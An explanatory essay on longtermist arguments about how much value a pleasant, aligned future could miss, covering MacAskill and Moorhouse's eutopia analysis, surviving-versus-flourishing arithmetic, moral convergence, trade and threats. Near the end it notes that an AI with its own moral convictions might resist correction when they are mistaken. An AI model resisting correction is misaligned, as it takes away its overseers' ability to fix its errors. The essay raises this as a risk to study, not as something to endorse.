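On nearly every view, a person who is gradually uploaded would still count, at least at first. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person in a second place, but gradual uploading avoids that problem because no original remains alongside the upload.

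Her experience might not stay the same. If the electronics did everything her neurons had done, she would still say she felt fine even if her consciousness had faded. A whole society could become unconscious this way while everyone in it reported that the procedure had gone well. Even if she is fully conscious and still herself, Dearnaley's warning applies, because being a person doesn't make her safe to trust with superhuman power.

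An unconscious civilisation is a problem for anyone who measures wellbeing by satisfied preferences. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a machine can have preferences, in the sense of pursuing goals intelligently, without being conscious. Trillions of such machines could have all their preferences satisfied, but many people would sooner give up this theory of wellbeing than call that future excellent. Anyone who judged futures by adaptiveness alone would also approve of it, although Hanson expects joy to be common and may doubt that the case would ever arise.

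The loss would also be hard to recognise from outside. Machines that had learned from human writing could write moving poems about their feelings without having any. The risk of a total loss that might go unnoticed gives people a strong reason not to hand over the future irreversibly until they understand consciousness much better.

People disagree most about digital successors that are indifferent to humans. Someone who cares only about total happiness could welcome them even if they let every human die, while most people alive now would be horrified. Leaving humans 0.01% of all resources would satisfy almost everyone, but indifferent successors would have no reason to do even that. Firm respect for other people's lives and property might be enough to protect humans. Developers would have to build in that respect before the successors gained power, and obedience would not be a substitute,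 because humans would no longer be giving the orders.

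## How much value a pleasant, aligned future could still miss

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that humanity could lose most of the value within its reach even if humans survive and stay in control, their AIs do what they ask, and nearly everyone gets most of what they want. On their view, life in such a future could be pleasant, but a different future would have been far better, and perhaps nobody would notice.

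### Gambles against extinction

They measure futures against the *best feasible future*, which is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. A *near-best future*, or *eutopia*, has at least 90% of that future's value, and a *mostly-great future* has at least 50%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse define these percentages by setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, then comparing every other future with gambles between the two. A future is worth 0.3 if it is as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A future is therefore less than mostly great if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better.

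This definition makes their conclusion harder to accept than it first sounds. If a peaceful, happy world is worth only 0.1, then a gamble with an 11% chance of the best feasible future and an 89% chance of extinction is better than that world. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such judgements seem bizarre.

### Flaws a utopia could hide

The test case is an imagined future called *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, and people bargain instead of fighting. The Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Someone who mainly wants people to live as they choose would surely call this mostly great.

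One reason for doubt is that many people already think the present world is a moral disaster despite its wealth. Opponents of abortion object to more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. People who care about animals point to the tens of billions that live in misery on farms. Many religious believers think most of humanity follows the wrong faith. These people can't all be right, but if any of them is, a society can grow rich and free while most of its members overlook an enormous wrong.

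Common-sense utopia could have several flaws of this kind. The most obvious is that it could be too small. A galaxy full of flourishing people might be billions of times more valuable than one flourishing solar system, but people in the solar system would gain nothing from filling the galaxy and might never see staying put as a failure.

The number of people also matters, and theories of value disagree about how. Suppose the same resources could support either 1 billion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 100 each or 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 5 each. The *total view* adds up everyone's wellbeing, so the larger population is five times better (500 billion against 100 billion). A *critical-level view* first subtracts a threshold from each person's wellbeing, so lives below the threshold reduce the total. With a threshold of 10, the smaller population is worth 90 billion and the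 larger one minus 500 billion. A society that chose the wrong theory could therefore lose all the value its future might have had, even if all its members were glad to be alive.

Digital minds create more ways for the future to go wrong. People might own happy digital workers and shut them down after each task. This might be harmless, but if owning a mind is wrong in itself, or if every shutdown is a death, people would be doing wrong on an astronomical scale. Even if neither is true, the workers might be much worse off than they could have been. Giving digital minds full rights could also be a mistake, if something about human values is especially important and digital minds outvote everyone who holds those values.

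Theories of wellbeing hardly conflict today, because health, money and education make people better off according to nearly all of them. The theories would conflict sharply once engineers could design minds from scratch, as they do over blissful "happiness machines".

A pleasant, aligned future could also miss out on value because of how the rest of the universe is divided. If whoever arrives first can keep what they find, a few greedy people may end up with nearly all of it. Dividing it equally among everyone alive would give many shares to people who waste them.

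A society might also ban the most valuable experiences, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs, or use up its resources because it cares too little about later generations. All of this could happen without any AI disobeying anyone, because task-aligned AI would help people carry out whatever they chose.

### The 36-fold difference

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses the possibility of such losses to argue that people who care about the long-run future focus too much on preventing catastrophe. He defines *surviving* as the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, whether from extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a loss. In MacAskill's *Supplement* (2026), the expected value of the future is roughly surviving multiplied by flourishing.

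If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, which is close to MacAskill's view, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would produce the same gain as guaranteeing survival.

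In general, if *S* is Surviving and *F* is Flourishing, the ratio of the two gains is

S(1 − F) / F(1 − S).

It exceeds one whenever *S* is greater than *F*. The first three rows below use MacAskill's figures. The last row is for someone who, like Soares, expects aligned superintelligence to achieve at least 95% of what is possible.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
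|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 80% | 95% | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on the estimate of Flourishing. The calculation also compares only the sizes of the two problems and doesn't estimate how much a year's work on either would achieve.

Reducing existential risk can conflict with maximising the future's expected value. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a case in which new bioweapons give terrorists a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would be more authoritarian and make civilisation permanently 5% less valuable. The expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Bostrom once suggested, as a rule of thumb, maximising the chance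 of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In this case, that rule would favour the government despite its lower expected value.

### One failure among five

Suppose the value of the future is calculated by scoring five factors between 0 and 1, such as the treatment of digital minds, population size, diversity, wellbeing and the use of space, and multiplying the scores together. Flourishing could then be as low as 10%.

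If all five factors score 0.9, the value is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If one of them falls to 0.1, the value becomes 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.07. The average score drops only from 0.9 to 0.74, but almost nine-tenths of the value is lost. Small shortfalls also compound, even when nothing goes badly wrong. With seven factors at 0.9, the value is about 0.48.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider random scores for each factor, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. With five factors, the average future then has a value of about 0.03. The 99.99th-percentile future has a value of about 0.64, and only about 0.6% of futures reach half of that.

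Some goods do seem to work this way. A person with good health, loving friends and plenty of money can still have a poor life because of severe depression. But multiplying also means that a complete failure on one factor makes the rest worthless, and many people would deny that a happy, free civilisation is worth nothing just because its members are too alike. If the value were the *average* of the scores, a complete failure on one of five factors would lose only a fifth of the possible value.

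The scores may not be independent either. A civilisation that reasons carefully about digital minds would probably reason carefully about population too. Shulman, who wrote about digital minds with Bostrom, argues that if the future depends on a very large number of fragile factors, fixing one of them still leaves a near-total failure, perhaps raising the future's value from one ten-billionth of the best possible to one billionth. He thinks more value is at stake in worlds where better reasoning and bargaining get things right systematically, and he would rather prevent disruptions to that process, such as a permanent dictatorship.

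The five-factor model partly supports him. If every factor scores 0.5, perfecting one doubles the value of the future, while raising all five to 0.6 multiplies it by about two and a half.

### Why most moral views are hard to satisfy

A list of possible flaws can't show that few likely futures would be mostly great, because most of those flaws might matter little on a tolerant moral view. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore look at whole families of moral views. They call a view *fussy* if very few likely futures would count as mostly great under it, and *easygoing* if many would.

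Some views set no upper limit on value. On the most plausible of these, doubling the resources doubles the value, provided they are used equally well. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, five times Nesov's figure. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would then achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

A civilization that filled every galaxy might still miss much of the value it could have created, because some uses of resources could be far better than nearly all others. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If minds unlike ours can feel much more than Russell did, a universe of ordinarily happy people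 would fall far short of the best possible future.

This part of the argument is weaker, and Forethought's 2026 paper takes no position on it. Perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. In informal polls, most people said they would not accept a 50% chance of death in return for an endless life of the best possible experiences. The range of possible uses of resources also doesn't show which uses are likely. For example, almost every way of arranging metal fails to produce a car, but car factories routinely produce them.

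Views that set no upper limit on value also have the awkward implication that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would take this as a reason to put a ceiling on value, but a ceiling helps less than one might expect, for reasons that depend on what it applies to.

If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, it makes almost no practical difference. The universe is probably vast and may hold countless alien civilisations, so humanity can change its total value only slightly. A very short stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight, so doubling humanity's resources still roughly doubles the value humanity adds.

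The ceiling could apply just to the difference humanity makes. Suppose *n* star systems of flourishing people are worth

n / (n + 1).

One star system, roughly a common-sense utopia, is then worth 0.5. A million together are worth almost 1, so good things alone can easily bring the value close to the maximum. But the future will probably contain some bad things too, so we need a rule for combining them with the good.

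One rule for valuing futures scores good and bad things separately. If humanity filled all of the about 10²² stars within reach with flourishing people, the good things would score almost 1. If a single star system were full of suffering instead, the bad things would score −0.5 by the same formula, and the total would fall just below 0.5. Two such systems would lower it to a third. Under this rule, a future has to be almost perfectly free of suffering to count as mostly great. The requirement would be even stricter if the score for suffering had no lower limit, which seems plausible because a hell could always be made worse by making it bigger.

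The other rule subtracts the bad from the good first and applies the formula to the result. Two star systems of suffering among 10²² then hardly matter, so this view is easygoing. But if a million galaxies of joy exactly cancelled a million of misery, the total would be zero, as bad as extinction, and adding one happy star system would raise it to 0.5, making the future mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that implausible. If there is no limit to how bad suffering can make a future, this view may also imply that extinction would be better than taking even a tiny risk of a universe full of misery.

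Their conclusion that easygoing views are unlikely to be right seems too strong. The easygoing view they reject has strange consequences, but so does a view that prefers near-certain extinction to a guaranteed utopia. Someone could reasonably find the easygoing view's consequences easier to accept. Someone could also reject the method, since some moral views don't put all futures on a single scale.

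Averaging across moral views doesn't settle how much value a common-sense utopia would miss, because the result depends on how the views are compared. If three equally weighted views value that utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8, the average is 0.53, which looks mostly great, but only if the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under the equal-gap assumption, that discovery should have cut the weight of the view without a ceiling on value to less than a billionth of what it was, which is absurd.

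Other ways of comparing the views give more influence to the view without a ceiling, and the choice of method can reverse a decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a cautious option, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with an ambitious one that has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Two of the methods they try favour the cautious option, one of them only narrowly, and another favours the ambitious option.

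### Would people come to agree?

People can hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, examines whether people would aim for the best futures. They would have to agree widely on which futures are best, be right about it and care enough to act. Coherent extrapolated volition relies on a similar hope about people's idealised wishes.

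People's agreement today is poor evidence that they will agree later. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but these help with almost any goal. Someone who wants as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants as many satisfied preferences as possible would both begin by curing malaria. They would pursue different things once disease and poverty were gone. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people today to walkers who set out from the same spot and have gone only ten metres. Being close together now doesn't mean they will be close after a hundred miles.

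Past moral progress is more encouraging, but much of it happened because the people who were wronged protested. Chickens and people who never come to exist can't protest, and engineers could design digital minds that never want to.

Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which might remove much disagreement. But people often don't want their deepest values examined. For example, you would probably buy your partner a birthday present today even if you suspected that you would no longer spend money on one after a million years of ethical reflection.

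There is little evidence so far that abundance would make people generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in around $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish wishes can also never be fully satisfied, such as the wish to live twice as long or to own more galaxies than a rival.

Settling whether moral truth exists wouldn't help much either. If it does exist, it may be so alien that people would avoid learning it, or learn it and not care. If it doesn't, there is no reason to expect people who start from different values to reach the same conclusion. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of mind produces them most efficiently.

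This is a strong case against complete agreement. But complete agreement is necessary only on the fussy views, where small differences destroy most of the value. On an easygoing view, people who agreed on avoiding suffering and respecting each other's freedom might do well enough.

Self-interest might conceivably lead to a very good future without any agreement on what to aim for. Hardly anyone has worked to make the whole world rich, yet trade between people who wanted to be rich themselves has largely had that effect. But people who care only about their own lives have no reason to create other good lives, and they may create servants with bad lives if that is useful to them.

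### Trading with people who disagree

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade. Suppose 99% of people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, and 1% are total utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible everywhere. Without trade, if each group controls resources in proportion to its numbers, the utilitarians get about 1% of what they want. If the majority keeps the Milky Way but trades the other galaxies to the utilitarians for something it values more, the utilitarians get all but one part in 20 billion of what they want, and the majority loses nothing it cares about.

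Groups could also share the same resources. If some people value only bliss and others only wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. Superintelligent negotiators could make such bargains easy to find and enforce.

Trade works best when people want different things. If the majority also wants every galaxy, perhaps to build temples in, there is much less to exchange. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess very roughly that if one person in a thousand has altruistic aims, these altruists would be about 1% of the people whose wants keep growing with their resources. Without good trades, they might get only about 1% of the future.

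Trade also requires that many groups have power and that the majority doesn't forbid what a minority values most. If a handful of people control everything, the right values may not be represented.

Threats are an even greater danger. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. The people with the best values may suffer most from this, because they are the least willing to make threats themselves.

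Even if trade made the future excellent, carrying out a few threats could ruin it. If resources spent on causing suffering do a hundred times as much harm as well-spent resources do good, spending 1% of all resources this way would outweigh the good done with the other 99%. On the moral views that score good and bad things separately, far less would be enough. A legal system might prevent such threats, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that all sides would accept one or that it would last. Little public research on these threats exists, partly because writing about them may encourage them.

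MacAskill once estimated that the future, if humanity survives, would achieve less than 1% of its potential value. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% after considering the prospect of convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after closer analysis. These estimates are personal judgements, not calculations, so the 36-fold difference depends on a guess.

### When a tiny fraction is still wonderful

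Moorhouse himself points out, in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026, that the numbers can give the wrong impression. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could contain more joy, freedom and discovery than all of human history, even though the figure makes it sound barren. The score measures only how far that future falls short of the best one, so it doesn't describe what living there would be like.

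Most people alive today would judge a future by what it is like to live there. If they could see common-sense utopia clearly, nearly all of them would be delighted, and learning that a 99.99th-percentile future would have been a million times better might not bother them. On a view with no upper limit on value, common-sense utopia would lose half its value relative to the best future if physicists discovered how to reach twice as many galaxies, even if no one's life changed.

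The gambles are also a questionable guide to what humans value. Many people would refuse to risk extinction for a better future because they think nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's lives, or because they love particular people who would die. Neither reason has much to do with how good that future would be. MacAskill and Moorhouse define value by which gamble is really better, not by which one people would choose, so these refusals don't prove them wrong. But if we distrust people's judgements about gambles, we lose one of the few ways of checking the scale against what people care about.

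MacAskill says the argument doesn't require believing in objective moral truth, because anyone can replace "the correct view" with "what I would want after ideal reflection". That is true, but someone whose reflection led to modest, local concerns would have little to worry about. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse describes such a person, who wants their own part of the universe to go well and the rest to be free of anything repugnant. He thinks that position is harder to defend than it looks, but not hopeless.

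### What anyone could do about it

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his position is the difficulty of doing anything useful. The effects of efforts to improve the very long run could easily fade away or be harmful, and nobody will be able to check the results. He therefore thinks work on flourishing is about as important as work on survival, rather than 36 times more important.

He would aim for *viatopia*, a condition from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future, rather than choose an ideal society now. Steps towards it might include preventing a small group from seizing power, temporarily banning claims to other star systems, and having treaties on digital minds expire unless governments renew them.

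MacAskill also wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values of its own, not only to accept correction. Such values could help if the people in charge never think to ask where they are going wrong. But they would make alignment riskier, because an AI with moral convictions might resist correction when its convictions were mistaken.

A reader in the discussion thread asked why anyone should aim for a distant island that, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's own account, humanity will probably miss. The reader would rather improve the ship, so that society reliably moves towards something better from wherever it is. In practice this is close to viatopia. The two could still conflict if reaching a very good, stable society made a better one unreachable. Someone who wanted only to improve the ship might gladly settle for the very good society, but someone who accepted MacAskill's numbers would have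 to keep aiming for the better one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that seeking power for yourself would do very little to secure the future you want, even if others will never come to share your values. Someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would still have only a ten-millionth. They think that person could probably do more good in worlds where people's values do converge, by slightly raising the chance that humanity survives or makes its decisions well.

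Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observes that longtermists, who give great weight to the effects of present choices on the far future, now focus more on risks from AI other than extinction. Alignment seems more promising to them than it used to, and AI is advancing quickly. But she thinks social influences may also explain the shift, so it is only weak evidence that anyone has found a reliable way to make the far future better.
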